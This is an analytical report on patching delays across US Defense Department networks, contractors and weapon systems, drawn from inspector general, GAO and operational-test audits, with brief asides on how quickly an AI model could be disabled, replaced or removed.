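Outsiders cannot test how quickly units patch classified networks, because only cleared staff may scan them and the results are usually classified too. The inspector general's auditors can run these tests, and in December 2016 Congress ordered them to audit how well the department and its contractors protected technical information on systems for shooting down ballistic missiles. That April, the director of the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which develops those systems, had told a House subcommittee that he was concerned about threats to the computers holding the information.

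The auditors reported on contractors in March 2018 and on government sites that December. The December report, the DoD Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018), is probably the fullest public account of patching on classified military networks, though officials redacted most of its numbers.

### Five missile-defense sites

In October 2018, 104 Defense Department facilities around the world managed missile-defense information. The auditors visited five locations at four installations, covering the Army, the Navy and the Missile Defense Agency. The five were not a statistical sample, so the results can't be generalized to the other 99.

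The auditors examined only classified networks, because the sites did not keep this information on unclassified ones. As at the finance agency, they compared two successive scans of each site. The scans ran from January to June 2018 and were mostly one to four months apart. The auditors also checked whether the flaws still open were on a plan of action and milestones. The audit began in February, so staff must have run the January scans without knowing exactly how auditors would use them.

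All five sites had found and fixed some flaws. Three had left other known flaws open without including all of them in a plan, and staff could not explain the omissions. In one case, officials said they had accepted the risk of some flaws but produced no document justifying the decision. The auditors gave dates for four of the open flaws.

| Open flaw | Scans that found it | State at the auditors' last check |
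|---|---|---|
| Critical, first identified in 1990 | January and April 2018 | Not fixed, April 2018 |
| Critical, first identified in 2013 | January and March 2018 | Not fixed, April 2018 |
| Critical, first identified in 2016 | February and April 2018 | Not fixed or in a plan, April 2018 |
| Subject of an alert due June 6, 2017 | April and June 2018 | Not fixed or in a plan, July 2018 |

By the auditors' definition, an attacker who used a critical flaw would probably gain privileged access to servers, so such flaws need patches immediately.

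### How long the flaws had been open

A flaw first identified in 1990 was still open in 2018, but the audit does not establish a patch lag of 28 years, because the affected machines were almost certainly newer than the flaw. The flaw may not have been on an ordinary computer, since the auditors' sources include scans of printers and network switches as well as Windows and Linux machines. It could also be a weak setting or an outdated protocol, which staff would fix by changing the configuration rather than installing a patch. Outsiders cannot check because officials removed the flaw's description.

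The scans establish a minimum for how long flaws stayed open. The critical flaw from 1990 was on the network in January and still there in April, so the site left it open for about three months after its own scan had reported it. The flaws from 2013 and 2016 stayed open for about two months or more, while one of the organizations allowed 7 days to fix critical flaws.

The alert due on June 6, 2017 is better evidence of patch lag because it set a deadline. When the auditors reviewed the site in July 2018, it was about 13 months late and still had not fixed the flaw, so the final lag was longer. Counting from the day Cyber Command issued the alert would add more time, probably a few weeks. But the affected machines may have joined the network after the deadline, as some probably did at the finance agency in 2011, and the auditors did not say how long the machines had been connected.

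The auditors probably chose these four flaws because they were striking, and the typical open flaw may have been much younger. They also counted, by severity, how many flaws each site had found and how many it had left open, which would show how typical the four were. Those counts are all blank in the public version, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of its flaws any site left open, though they can for the finance agency.

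Even the full counts would include some flaws that were less exposed than they looked, because a scanner that finds old software on a machine may not detect a firewall rule elsewhere that keeps attackers away from it. The auditors expected sites relying on such protections to record them in a plan, but many of the flaws at the three sites were not listed in any plan.

### The two sites that met the standard

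At one of the two sites that passed, the later scan repeated some entries from the earlier one, but all of them had the severity code "informational", which means they had no significant effect on the network.

The other site still had medium and low flaws, but the auditors accepted its plan to fix them by July 30, 2019, about 13 months after the June 2018 scan. A site could therefore pass with flaws that it planned to leave open for another 13 months, while a different site failed partly because of a flaw that was 13 months overdue. This seems fair as a judgment of management, since the flaws on the plan were less serious and officials knew about them. But the finding that three of five sites failed is a poor guide to how fast any of the five patched.

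The same audit has some evidence on how fast the sites could make other changes to a classified network. In April 2017 the department approved a type of login token for systems that could not read its smart cards, and one site began testing the tokens 17 months later. Officials at a site with no intrusion detection on its classified network asked for money to buy it in December 2017 and were still waiting for approval the following September. But when the auditors found 34 people still logging in with only a password after the permitted period, some for up to seven years, an administrator corrected 33 of the accounts.

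The quick change was to an account setting that one person controlled, while the slow ones required new equipment and someone else's approval. Disabling an AI model on a classified server would probably be like changing the account setting, at least if one administrator controls the server. Replacing the model would be more like buying new equipment.

### Status of the recommendations

The auditors recommended that the heads of the organizations make plans to fix flaws on time at all their missile-defense facilities, including the ones the auditors had not visited. None of the officials replied to the draft, so every recommendation was unresolved when the report came out.

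In May 2024 the DoD Inspector General still listed the recommendation on fixing flaws promptly as open, more than five years after making it. The public entry leaves out who has to act. A recommendation stays open until the auditors verify the correction, so the entry does not show that the 2018 flaws were still there.

No later status seems to be public. The DoW OIG's June 2026 summary counted 41 recommendations on vulnerability and patch management, 35 of them closed, but it gave no breakdown by report and covered only reports issued since March 2019. That excludes both the December 2018 audit and the contractor audit.

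### The Global Command and Control System

Commanders use the Global Command and Control System-Joint to plan and run operations and to share a picture of forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Security Controls Over the Department of Defense's Global Command* (2020) covered seven of the sites the department considered critical to the system. Of the 17 security controls the auditors checked, staff had not consistently implemented eight, including vulnerability management.

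The department had approved the system once, centrally, with a "type authorization" that let many sites install it as long as each one put the required security controls in place. Cybersecurity officials at all seven sites said they thought DISA was responsible for the controls. The site commanders had not appointed the officials who were supposed to put them in place.

Under the Marine Corps rules of 2008, a unit had to wait for a central program office before it could patch this same system. Staff at the seven sites had the opposite problem, leaving the work undone because they assumed that a central agency was doing it. An AI model that the department approves once and installs at many sites could cause similar confusion over who has to remove it.

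The public summary does not include scan counts, so it does not show how long flaws stayed open. The auditors closed all their recommendations to one site because the system no longer operated there, so a closed recommendation does not necessarily mean that a system was repaired.

### Findings that officials withheld

The DoD Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) examined the places where users connect to SIPRNet at six Army, Navy and Air Force bases. Officials there had not corrected problems reported in earlier audits. The full report is classified, and the findings in the three-page public summary concern missing access forms and unverified security training. According to Nextgov's *Problems with Pentagon's Classified Data Access Could Put Lives at Risk* (2019), officials redacted two other issues, one as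 secret and one as for official use only.

The public text doesn't mention patching, but the DoW OIG's 2026 summary lists this audit among the reports with findings on vulnerability or patch management. The classified version therefore probably has at least one finding about unfixed flaws or missing patches. Someone who read only the 2019 summary would have concluded that the auditors found no such problems.

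The December 2024 audit of classified mobile devices is another example, and the 2026 summary puts it in the same group. In one recommendation, still open in May 2025, the DoD Inspector General listed eight things that components should ensure in their device programs. Officials replaced four of them with rows of X's. The other four are complete inventory records, full training, full user agreements and a yearly review of incident response plans. Only the inventory clearly bears on patching, and readers can't tell whether any of the hidden items do.

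There are good reasons to withhold some of this, since a list of unfixed flaws at a named missile-defense site would help an attacker, particularly while the flaws remained open. Officials removed the site names, the flaw descriptions, the counts and the text of the rule the sites had broken, but left the dates of a few old flaws. The public version of the December 2018 audit may therefore make patching on classified networks look slower than it was. The SIPRNet and mobile device audits could have the opposite effect, because readers may mistake missing findings for good results.

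Details of these audits can stay secret for years. The missile-defense audit has a declassification date of June 28, 2043, when its flaw counts will be mainly of historical interest. Musgrave, the MuckRock requester who obtained the DISA audit, asked for an earlier audit of Navy commands' SIPRNet access points in December 2014, and the DoD Inspector General (2018) sent him a redacted copy almost four years later, in September 2018.

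### Contractors' classified and unclassified machines

The department's officials often treat classified networks as a separate problem. These networks may get patches later than unclassified ones, because staff may have to carry updates over on disc and may feel less urgency about a network that outsiders cannot reach. Testing this requires figures for both kinds of network from the same organization. The closest thing to a public comparison covers a single company.

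The first of the two missile-defense audits is the DoD Inspector General's *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations* (2018). The auditors chose 12 of the MDA's 631 contracts, again not statistically, and visited seven of the ten contractors that held them. They identified the companies only by letter, A to G, and published their flaw counts in full. All seven handled unclassified missile-defense information. Five also handled classified information, but only three of them, Contractors D, E and G, had a classified system in operation.

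Contractors D and G did not scan their classified workstations for flaws. Their staff checked only that the machines matched an approved list of software versions. They thought scanning was unnecessary because the workstations did not connect to the company network or the internet, and because a government agency inspected them every year. Contractor E scanned only the classified workstations that connected to the MDA's secure network.

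| Contractor E | Classified workstations | Unclassified network |
|---|---|---|
| Scans compared | June and September 2017 | June and August 2017 |
| Flaws in the first scan | 1,346 | 600 |
| Still open at the second scan | 483 (36%) | 47 (8%) |
| High-severity flaws still open | 14 | 22 |

A much larger share of flaws stayed open on the classified machines than on the unclassified network, although staff had about a month longer to fix the classified ones. However, 393 of the 483 open flaws on the classified machines were below medium severity. The unclassified network started with fewer than half as many flaws but had more high-severity ones left open. Contractor E's security officer said that all 14 high-severity flaws on the classified side were false positives, which would mean the scanned machines there had no serious open flaws, but he offered no evidence.

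Contractor E's network administrators said they fixed flaws according to the company's priorities rather than by severity, which may explain some of this. The auditors did not publish how many high-severity flaws the first scans found, so we can't tell on which side the company fixed a larger share of them. The classified figures also leave out the workstations that nobody scanned, which may well have been the worst.

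The differences between companies were larger than the difference within Contractor E. On unclassified networks, Contractor B had 9 of 821 flaws (1 percent) left after about a month. Contractor G had 267 of 305 (88 percent) left after a similar interval, and all 267 were critical or high. Contractor E's 36 percent on classified machines is well within that range. Who runs a network may affect its patching more than whether it is classified, although a sample of seven hand-picked companies cannot establish this.

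Some unclassified systems also went unscanned. Contractor D had worked with missile-defense information since March 2011 but did not scan its unclassified servers until May 2017, during the audit. Its IT director said he had not known that scanning was required. Contractor F had not scanned the one unclassified workstation it used for the work.

### Isolation as a reason to wait

Isolation reduces the danger from an unpatched flaw. An attacker can try a known flaw on any server reachable from the internet, but needs an insider, a stolen device or an infected disc to get into a separate network. A commander with few administrators could reasonably patch the internet-facing machines first. The 2020 instruction seems to allow this, since it requires weighing a system's value against the cost and expected losses.

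Keeping a network off the internet protects its unpatched machines less when the controls around it are weak, as they were at several of the missile-defense sites. According to the DoD Inspector General, officials at some sites did not monitor how much classified data people copied to discs and drives, and one site had no intrusion detection on its classified network. At one facility, a door sensor had been unreliable for about four years, and security footage showed a visitor getting in without authorization by pulling the door open.

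Isolation does not justify a failure to scan either. Contractors D and G could have scanned their workstations and decided that most of the flaws they found could wait. Without scans, they had no list of flaws on which to base that decision, and the MDA could not have checked it. Similarly, an order to delete an AI model's weights could miss a copy on a stand-alone workstation that no tool examines.

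The department may already have better evidence on whether classified systems lag. Under a federal information security law, the inspector general reviews the department every year and has recently asked its components how extensively they use vulnerability scanning and patch management. The inspector general's description of the results reported in April 2025 separates systems outside the "national security" category, which legally includes classified networks, from at least one other group. Officials redacted the findings for both.

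## Department-wide reviews by GAO and the inspector general

Nobody has published the same measurement of patching speed across every component at two dates, so it is harder to tell whether the whole department has gotten faster than whether one site has. But GAO and the inspector general have reviewed the department as a whole several times since 2001, and their reviews at least record what its leaders knew about patching at the time.

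### Missing reports in 2001

In December 2000 the inspector general found that only the Navy and Marine Corps were sending DISA the compliance reports that alerts required, according to GAO's *Challenges to Improving DOD's Incident Response Capabilities* (2001). GAO concluded that officials did not know whether critical systems were still open to known methods of attack.

Security assessments could have filled some of the gap. In 2000 the services and the National Security Agency (NSA) completed more than 150 of them and found hundreds of flaws. But they generally assessed a network only when a commander or an audit agency asked, so some networks could go unexamined. The teams usually did not check whether anyone had fixed the flaws, and the services did not share results, so another base with the same flaw might never learn of it. Some flaws were in systems that the officials who received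 the results were not responsible for, and no procedure ensured that the systems' owners fixed them.

The department agreed with GAO's findings. Space Command, which then oversaw network defense, had held a conference in December 2000 on linking alert compliance to commanders' reports on their units' readiness, but it had taken no final action when GAO finished its review. GAO did not test any networks itself. Its review is good evidence of how little the department knew, but it doesn't show how many days units took to patch.

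### The Cyber Discipline plan

In October 2015 the Deputy Secretary of Defense signed the Cybersecurity Discipline Implementation Plan, which gave commanders and supervisors 17 tasks for removing preventable flaws from the network. One task was to keep all servers and network devices, such as routers, fully patched. The department's chief information officer was responsible for overseeing ten of the tasks, including this one, and the deputy secretary wanted that group to be 90 percent complete by the end of September 2018.

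The department met its targets for six of the ten tasks and missed four, according to GAO's *DOD Needs to Take Decisive Actions to Improve Cyber Hygiene* (2020). It met one target by moving 11,000 web servers behind a protective perimeter and missed another for security software on individual machines. The results for the other eight tasks, including patching, are classified, but the totals imply that the department missed its targets for three of them.

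If officials counted by server, meeting the 90 percent target could still have left one in ten servers unpatched. That is ten times the share that the finance agency allowed itself in 2011.

Officials told GAO that some components ran systems too old to meet the requirements. The components had no plans with completion dates for the four unfinished tasks. The chief information officer's staff had not asked for any, because they believed components would carry out an order the deputy secretary had signed. The alert program, by contrast, required a unit to have a dated plan for even a single unpatched machine.

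The state of the other seven tasks was unknown because the deputy secretary had not assigned anyone to report on them. They included disabling links in emails, physically securing network equipment and reporting commercial internet connections. None was about patching, so the missing reports are evidence of weak oversight more than of slow patching. The network defense headquarters checked some related requirements when it inspected units, but it inspected only a sample of them, and nobody combined the results.

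The department fully accepted only one of GAO's seven recommendations. It rejected a recommendation to put someone in charge of the seven untracked tasks, arguing that its priorities had changed since 2015. The deputy secretary now had a classified list of the ten most critical risk areas, and progress was assessed every quarter. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO, DOD Spar Over Cyber Hygiene Findings*, officials wrote that monitoring lower-risk areas from almost five years earlier would "frustrate the department's efforts to keep pace" with its adversaries.

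GAO replied that the department had not shown it had reassessed the seven tasks, and that no senior official had cancelled them in writing. The department was also planning to require similar basic precautions from some of its contractors. The department's argument is reasonable for a task like disabling email links, which may matter less as threats change. It does not apply to patching, which the chief information officer was still tracking. The department's response on the four missed targets is classified, so outsiders can't judge it.

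By 2020 the secretary and other senior leaders were receiving a regular "Cyber Hygiene Scorecard" on the ten tasks. It included the number of unresolved vulnerabilities. Leaders therefore had much more information than in 2001, when two of the four services were not sending in the required reports. But the department does not publish the number, and it would not show how quickly vulnerabilities are fixed.

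### Corrective plans at the Defense Logistics Agency

The Defense Logistics Agency buys and distributes supplies for the armed forces. GAO examined six of its inventory systems, which agency officials had described as critical, and counted 1,627 corrective action plans for security weaknesses. The agency allowed up to 365 days to complete a plan. GAO's *Defense Logistics Agency Needs to Address Risk Management Deficiencies in Inventory Systems* (2021) gives an average of 485 days for the 1,115 plans, or 69 percent, that missed the limit.

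The plans that had run past the 365-day limit were about 120 days over it on average. If the other 512 plans had each run for between 0 and 365 days, the average for all 1,627 would be between about 332 and 447 days. GAO described the late plans as "ongoing", so many of them probably took longer in the end.

The plans covered security weaknesses in general, and some probably called for new equipment or a written procedure, so these figures don't measure patch lag either. They are better evidence of how long an agency may leave a weakness open once it has a plan. A unit could meet a 21-day alert by filing a plan on the last day and then, under a limit like this one, take another year to install the patch.

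Part of the delay was administrative. During GAO's review, 338 plans were waiting for waivers, which formally accept the risk. The agency acknowledged that the time it took to approve waivers was a root cause of the backlog.

The department can work much faster when a failure stops people from doing their jobs. In July 2015 attackers used fake emails to break into the unclassified email system of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. GAO noted in its 2020 review that the system was down for 11 days while specialists rebuilt the network, which affected the work of about 4,000 people. If operators disabled an AI model that thousands of people used, the replacement would probably get similar attention. A flawed model that stayed in use under a plan to fix it might wait as long as the logistics agency's weaknesses did.

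### Air Force control systems

The longest delays in these reviews involve the control systems that run services such as electricity and water on Air Force bases. Congress ordered the department to look for flaws in its critical infrastructure in December 2016, and an NSA team assessed 29 installations between July 2019 and September 2021. Auditors visited five of them in 2025 for DoW OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026).

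The Air Force had fully or partly dealt with some of the flaws in the auditors' sample, had plans for others, and had done nothing about the rest. Officials redacted every count, so readers can't tell whether the Air Force neglected a handful of the flaws or most of them. But the last assessment ended in September 2021, so the Air Force had known for at least three and a half years about any flaw the auditors found still open between May and August 2025.

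A patch would have fixed only some of these flaws. One was apparently a missing diagram of how data moved through a network. Another was outdated software on a computer, which the auditors found had still not been updated. Officials there showed them a contract that included software updates, and the auditors counted the flaw as having a plan to fix it.

All five bases relied on contractors and lacked staff with the expertise to fix some of the flaws. At one base, the auditors could not confirm all the fixes that a former security manager had reported, so they asked the base to recheck everything the manager had marked as done. As at the finance agency in 2011, headquarters thought the network was in better condition than it was, though here one person's records seem to have been the cause.

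Other organizations, including DISA and the Defense Logistics Agency, owned some of the systems on these bases. The Air Force's civil engineering center, which led the work, set aside the flaws in them because its officials assumed the NSA team had examined those systems by mistake. The center began notifying most of the owners only after the auditors raised the issue. GAO had described nearly the same problem in 2001. Control systems are harder to update than office computers, so these delays should not be taken as typical of the whole department, but the failure to tell owners about flaws had little to do with the technology.

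### The 2025 information security review

*The DoD's FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025), one of the DoD inspector general's annual reviews, is heavily redacted. Officials removed the names of the security controls that components had failed to put in place and the number of systems affected, but they left in the auditors' method, which gives some information about the missing figures.

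The auditors treated a control as generally in place if components reported it for at least 75 percent of their authorized systems outside the "national security" category. Three controls for fixing software flaws did not reach that level, so for each of them, more than a quarter of the systems either lacked the control or had no record of it. The review did not include patch times, and a system without one of these controls may still get its patches on time. But the components supplied the data themselves, and any errors more likely overstated the number of systems with the controls than understated it.

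The central records had other mistakes. Five components had listed some systems as having a newer kind of continuous security approval, which required permission from the department's senior information security officer. By September 2024 that officer had not approved any. By October, three of the components had corrected their entries, but the Army and the Air Force had not.

The chief information officer's staff also told the auditors in October 2024 that they lacked a complete inventory of the outside software the department used. Without one, officials cannot quickly find every system that needs a particular patch. An inventory of AI models could be even harder to compile, because buyers may not know which model a supplier has built into a larger product.

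The inspector general described the department's overall rating, which is redacted, as "relatively constant" from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024. The rating uses a five-level scale to measure how well the department has established its security practices, so faster patching might not have changed it. The federal government also cut the number of measures from 66 to 37 over those years and changed the scoring. The steady rating is therefore weak evidence that little improved, and it does not support a claim that patching got much faster.

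### Civilian agencies and companies

Auditors have found similar problems at civilian agencies. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), an April 2026 audit of 45 high-impact systems at the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, found that the agency was using outdated security standards and failing to track and fix known flaws. An August 2025 audit found unfixed flaws in the Department of Energy's unclassified systems, according to Executive Gov, a news site about federal management.

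The military is therefore not unusual in leaving known flaws unfixed. Air traffic control is a useful comparison because its operators, like many military units, cannot easily take a system out of service to install a patch. But these findings do not show which organization patches faster, because they cover only whether staff fixed flaws, not how long the fixes took.

Companies may differ too much for a single industry figure to be useful. Among the missile-defense contractors alone, the share of flaws still open after about a month ranged from 1 to 88 percent.

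A fair comparison would measure what share of machines affected by the same flaw were still unpatched 30 days after the vendor released a patch, at the department, at civilian agencies and at companies. CISA's public catalog of flaws under attack would be a good starting point, since every organization could use the same list. The department would also have to publish results from its own tracking system, and it has good security reasons not to do that while the flaws remain open. Publishing figures a year or two old would be less risky and would still show whether the military was slower.

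### Closed recommendations

In June 2026, DoW OIG counted 41 recommendations on vulnerabilities and patches from 12 reports issued between March 2019 and May 2026. Of these, 35 were closed and 6 were still open, a closure rate of 85 percent. That rate may overstate progress, because the inspector general closes a recommendation once officials have done what they agreed to do, which is often to write a procedure or start a review.

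The logistics agency's case shows how this can happen. GAO closed all five of its recommendations to the agency, largely because the agency had revised its procedures and added checks to its records. To address the backlog of waivers, the agency began requiring a quarterly memo for each system with overdue fixes, explaining the delay and giving a plan for finishing. It had processed 16 of these memos by March 2022. GAO did not publish a new average when it closed the recommendations, so the late plans could still be taking 485 days on average.

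The number of open recommendations depends partly on the age of the reports. The Air Force audit came out less than seven weeks before the June summary. It made four recommendations, and the Air Force promised to finish work on them between September and December 2026. Those four probably make up most of the six still open. A summary written in April 2026 might have shown almost all recommendations closed, even though the Air Force's flaws were already years old.

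In 2017 GAO found that officials had closed tasks under the department's cyber strategy before completing them, and it recommended stricter criteria for closing tasks. The department had not carried out that recommendation by January 2020.

The 12 reports can't show a trend, because the inspector general selected them for their subject and each covered different systems. One found that offices that bought computer equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic had scanned products for flaws before buying or using them, or had written plans to correct the flaws.

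In the June summary, the inspector general gave a date for only one flaw, which was in mobile apps that DISA offered to staff and let an attacker run malicious code on Android phones. The government published the flaw in August 2020. The advisory on those apps appears to be the one from February 2023, about 30 months later. But the summary does not record when DISA began offering the apps or when it dealt with the flaw, so the patch lag is unknown.

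A second scan after a closure, like the one at the finance agency but also recording the age of each flaw, would be much better evidence that patching lag had shortened.

### Less time before an attack

Even if units patch as fast as they did ten years ago, their networks may now be in more danger. The inspector general warned in June 2026 that attackers can now target a newly known flaw within hours, where they once needed weeks. During testing, an unnamed developer's latest AI model had found more than 10,000 high-severity and critical flaws and created ways to exploit every major operating system and web browser. The inspector general cited no data for the claim about hours, and attackers do not necessarily exploit flaws as soon as they can.

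The effect on exposure could still be large. Suppose attackers need 14 days to build a working attack after a flaw becomes public, and a unit installs the patch on day 21. The unit is exposed to that attack for 7 days. If attackers need only 6 hours, the unit is exposed for nearly 21 days, even though it patches just as quickly.

The number of patches could also rise, since vendors have to issue fixes for the flaws that AI tools find. Staff who were already behind would then have more patches to test and install in the same time. The inspector general told officials to reconsider their timelines for fixing flaws but did not suggest a number of days.

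## Operational tests and red teams on weapon systems and ships

Aircraft, missiles and warships have many of the same software flaws as office computers, partly because many use the same commercial products. Vulnerability scans are the main evidence on office networks, but they are less useful for weapons because they can disrupt the system. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes tests in which a simple scan shut down parts of a weapon system. In one case, testers had to stop for safety reasons.

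Most of the public evidence on weapons comes from red teams, which attack a system as an enemy might and report whether they got in. The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees realistic tests of new systems and publishes a summary every year. These tests can show that a known flaw was open on the day of the test, but they are much weaker evidence of how long it had been open.

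### A 21-day limit and months of testing

Officials at one weapon program told GAO that they had 21 days from a patch's release to apply it, but that fully testing a patch could take months because the system was so complex. If testing takes three months, the patch reaches weapons in service at least 90 days after its release, more than four times the limit. GAO doesn't say whether the program could meet the limit by filing a plan instead of applying the patch.

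This is one program's account. GAO interviewed officials at nine unnamed program offices, chosen to cover every service rather than to be a representative sample. The officials had some reason to describe the delay as unavoidable, but GAO agreed that there are valid reasons to postpone or skip patches on weapons. A faulty patch that would be a nuisance in an email system could be catastrophic in an aircraft or a missile. A program office also can't sensibly test a patch to flight controls the way it might test one for desktop computers, by installing it on a few and seeing whether anyone complains.

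### Why weapons and ships take longer

The delay starts with approval. Before a weapon enters service, an authorizing official has to judge that its cyber risk is acceptable, based on tests of a particular combination of hardware, software and settings. A patch changes that combination, so engineers have to repeat at least some of the tests. They may have to test the whole weapon, because an update to one component can affect others. According to GAO, the department had developed its security controls for ordinary information systems. By 2018 its policies let programs adapt the controls to weapons but did not yet specify how.

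Program offices also depend on contractors. If the company that built a system controls the source code or test equipment, the office has to wait for the company to produce a fix, and may have to negotiate a price if the contract doesn't cover the work. Some offices may not know what needs patching. Defense officials told GAO that programs may not know which industrial control systems are inside their weapons. On a ship, these systems can control the engines and fire suppression.

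The patch then has to reach the ship or unit. A ship at sea receives it over a satellite link that also carries operational traffic. If the link can spare 1 megabit per second, a 4-gigabyte update takes about nine hours, provided the connection never drops. That may be acceptable for one urgent patch but not for every update to every system on board. Sending the weights of a large AI model at that rate could take days.

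Finally, someone has to take the system out of service to install the patch. GAO found that some deployed systems may receive patches only when they return to specific locations, so a short delay can become a long one. Suppose a ship leaves port 60 days after a patch's release and returns on day 240. If engineers finish testing on day 50, the crew can install the patch before leaving. If they finish on day 90, the ship gets the patch on day 240, so 40 more days of testing delay it by about six months.

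Programs may also combine several months of patches into one release to avoid repeating long tests. If a program collects patches for six months and then tests them together for three, a patch that arrives just before the cutoff waits three months and one that arrives just after it waits nine. The average wait is six months, and every patch would miss a 21-day limit even if the program kept to its schedule.

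Many weapons now in service were also designed before the department paid much attention to cybersecurity. Officials and experts told GAO that the acquisition process put little emphasis on it until around 2014. The department has since changed its requirements, but mainly for new programs. GAO thought weapons developed under the new rules could take many years to reach operational testing and enter service.

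### Known flaws that testers used again

In one test that GAO reviewed, the program had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the test team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Program officials said they had identified a solution and blamed contractor error for the failure to put it in place. In another test, the team exploited 10 flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

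Long testing doesn't seem to explain why the 19 flaws went uncorrected, since officials had a solution and gave a different reason for the delay. A program office that relies on a contractor to install fixes needs to check that they were installed. Nobody seems to have checked here, or the office would probably have known the flaws remained before the red team arrived.

These two cases can't show how often programs leave known flaws open, because GAO picked them as examples and left out details that might identify the weapons. GAO also didn't report the time between assessments, so the 19 flaws could have been open for a few months or several years. Some may not have needed a patch, since testers also count weak passwords and unencrypted messages as flaws. Because GAO looked mainly at weapons under development, a program may have fixed its flaws before the weapon entered service.

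### Patching in the annual test reports

DOT&E's annual reports repeatedly list unpatched software as a problem. In fiscal 2013, testers found about 400 flaws of all kinds in 33 systems, and about 90 percent of them could have been found earlier in development, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. C4ISRNET's *Audit finds gaps in cybersecurity of critical DOD systems* (2015) listed unpatched or outdated software among the problems in the fiscal 2014 report. Teams ran 33 operational tests in fiscal 2015, and DOT&E's *FY15 Cybersecurity* listed failure to patch known flaws as one of four common shortfalls, along with poorly managed passwords and other credentials, incorrect settings, and services or connections that gave attackers a way in. Software patching was still a persistent problem in the fiscal 2017 report, according to Defense Daily's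 *DOT&E Report*.

The cybersecurity chapters for 2014 and 2015 don't give the number of systems that were missing patches, so "common" could mean a third of them or nearly all. The totals are also hard to compare from year to year, because teams test different systems each time. Sources give different totals for 2014. C4ISRNET reported tests of more than 40 systems, while DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity* counted 21 operational tests. The larger figure may include other kinds of tests.

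The same reports have some of the best evidence that patching improved. DOT&E found in fiscal 2014 that compliance with network security standards exceeded 85 percent overall and had risen since 2013 in all but two areas. Components had improved at installing patches on time and at other security tasks, and red teams reported that some beginner and intermediate attacks worked less often as a result. The next year, testers confirmed that current patches and good settings on a network noticeably slowed them down. In fiscal 2018, red teams again had more trouble getting into some systems, according to MeriTalk, though DOT&E judged that defenses were not improving faster than adversaries' abilities.

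The red-team results are more convincing than a component's own compliance figure because the teams were trying to get in. But much of this evidence comes from exercises on combatant command networks and may not apply to weapons. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E still found significant flaws in nearly every new program it tested. Program managers had worked to fix flaws from earlier years, but the tests revealed new ones.

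DOT&E also warned in 2014 that a dedicated attacker would probably get into a network unless compliance approached 100 percent. By that standard, even the 90 percent target in the Cyber Discipline plan a year later was too low. But red teams that year got in mainly through vulnerable web services and deceptive emails, then used stolen passwords to spread, so a successful attack doesn't necessarily mean that patching was slow.

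Staff can also lose patches while defending a network. In some 2014 exercises, they responded to a suspected attack by reloading software from the original copy, which can remove patches installed later.

There is less public evidence on ships. In fiscal 2015 testers examined the Littoral Combat Ship and CANES, the Navy's shipboard network, and assessed an exercise involving the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. DOT&E's chapter doesn't give separate results for any of them. DOT&E had sent the Navy a memorandum about the security of ships' data links in June 2014, and it wrote in its fiscal 2015 report that the Navy had addressed flaws in ships' data links. If these were the same flaws, the Navy may have dealt with them in about a year, but DOT&E did not say whether the Navy had patched every ship.

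More recent editions suggest that testers have trouble keeping up. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that they lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against cyber warfare and AI. DOT&E also described testing in commercial cloud environments as a challenge. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the set of systems Cyber Command uses for its own operations, could keep working under a cyber attack, according to the latest edition, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026).

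### The 2020 follow-up audit

In March 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general published an audit of whether components had fixed the flaws that the department's red teams had found. In June 2026 the inspector general's public listing still showed four of the audit's recommendations as open. One was for the head of Southern Command, which directs US forces in Central and South America, to rank every unmitigated flaw from red team reports and adversarial tests by risk. The commander was to mitigate the high-risk flaws immediately and include any that had to wait in an approved plan.

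This recommendation implies that the command had not fixed some flaws that red teams had reported, and probably that its plans did not cover all of them. The listing doesn't state how many flaws remained or why.

The listing shows four open recommendations for the red team audit, but DoW OIG counted six that month across 12 reports, including this one, and the Air Force audit probably accounts for four of those. That would leave at most two for the red team audit. Some of its four may not concern patching, since the audit also covered problems facing the red teams themselves. The listing may also be out of date.

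DoD OIG's *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) would have been more relevant to weapons, because it was about whether components had corrected flaws that testers found in new programs. The file name of the inspector general's January 8, 2020 memorandum labels it a termination, so the audit probably ended without findings.

### What adversarial tests measure

Since August 2014, DOT&E's procedures have divided cyber testing of a new system into two phases. In a cooperative assessment, testers work openly with the program office, examine all the system's main connections and list the flaws so the office can fix them. In an adversarial assessment, a red team attacks a unit that is using the system, and testers judge whether the unit can still carry out its mission.

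Unlike a scan, an adversarial assessment can show whether an attacker could use a flaw. But most assessments last a few days to a few weeks, and one team in GAO's review had only 41 hours. Teams look for the easiest way in, so a team that guesses an administrator's password may never look at unpatched software elsewhere in the system.

Some program officials told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an attacker would have. Test organizations and the NSA answered that real attackers don't face the testers' limits on time and money. That answer seems persuasive on whether an attacker could get in, but neither side's argument bears on how long the flaws had gone unfixed.

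Like the scans at the finance agency, a test on a single date tends to find the flaws that staff are slowest to fix. Suppose 100 flaws appear in a system evenly over a year, and staff fix 90 of them in 10 days each and the other 10 in a year each. The mean time to patch is about 46 days. On a typical day about 12 flaws are open, 10 of them slow to fix. A red team would find that most open flaws had been there for months, although staff had fixed 90 percent of all flaws within 10 days.

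Testing the same system twice would help show how quickly flaws are fixed, but the tests can be years apart. DOT&E sent memoranda with findings on Defense Connect Online, the department's chat and collaboration system, in September 2010 and November 2013. If a flaw reported in the first had been fixed by the second, the fix could have taken a week or three years. For weapons already in service, GAO found in 2018 that the department had no permanent process for repeating assessments.

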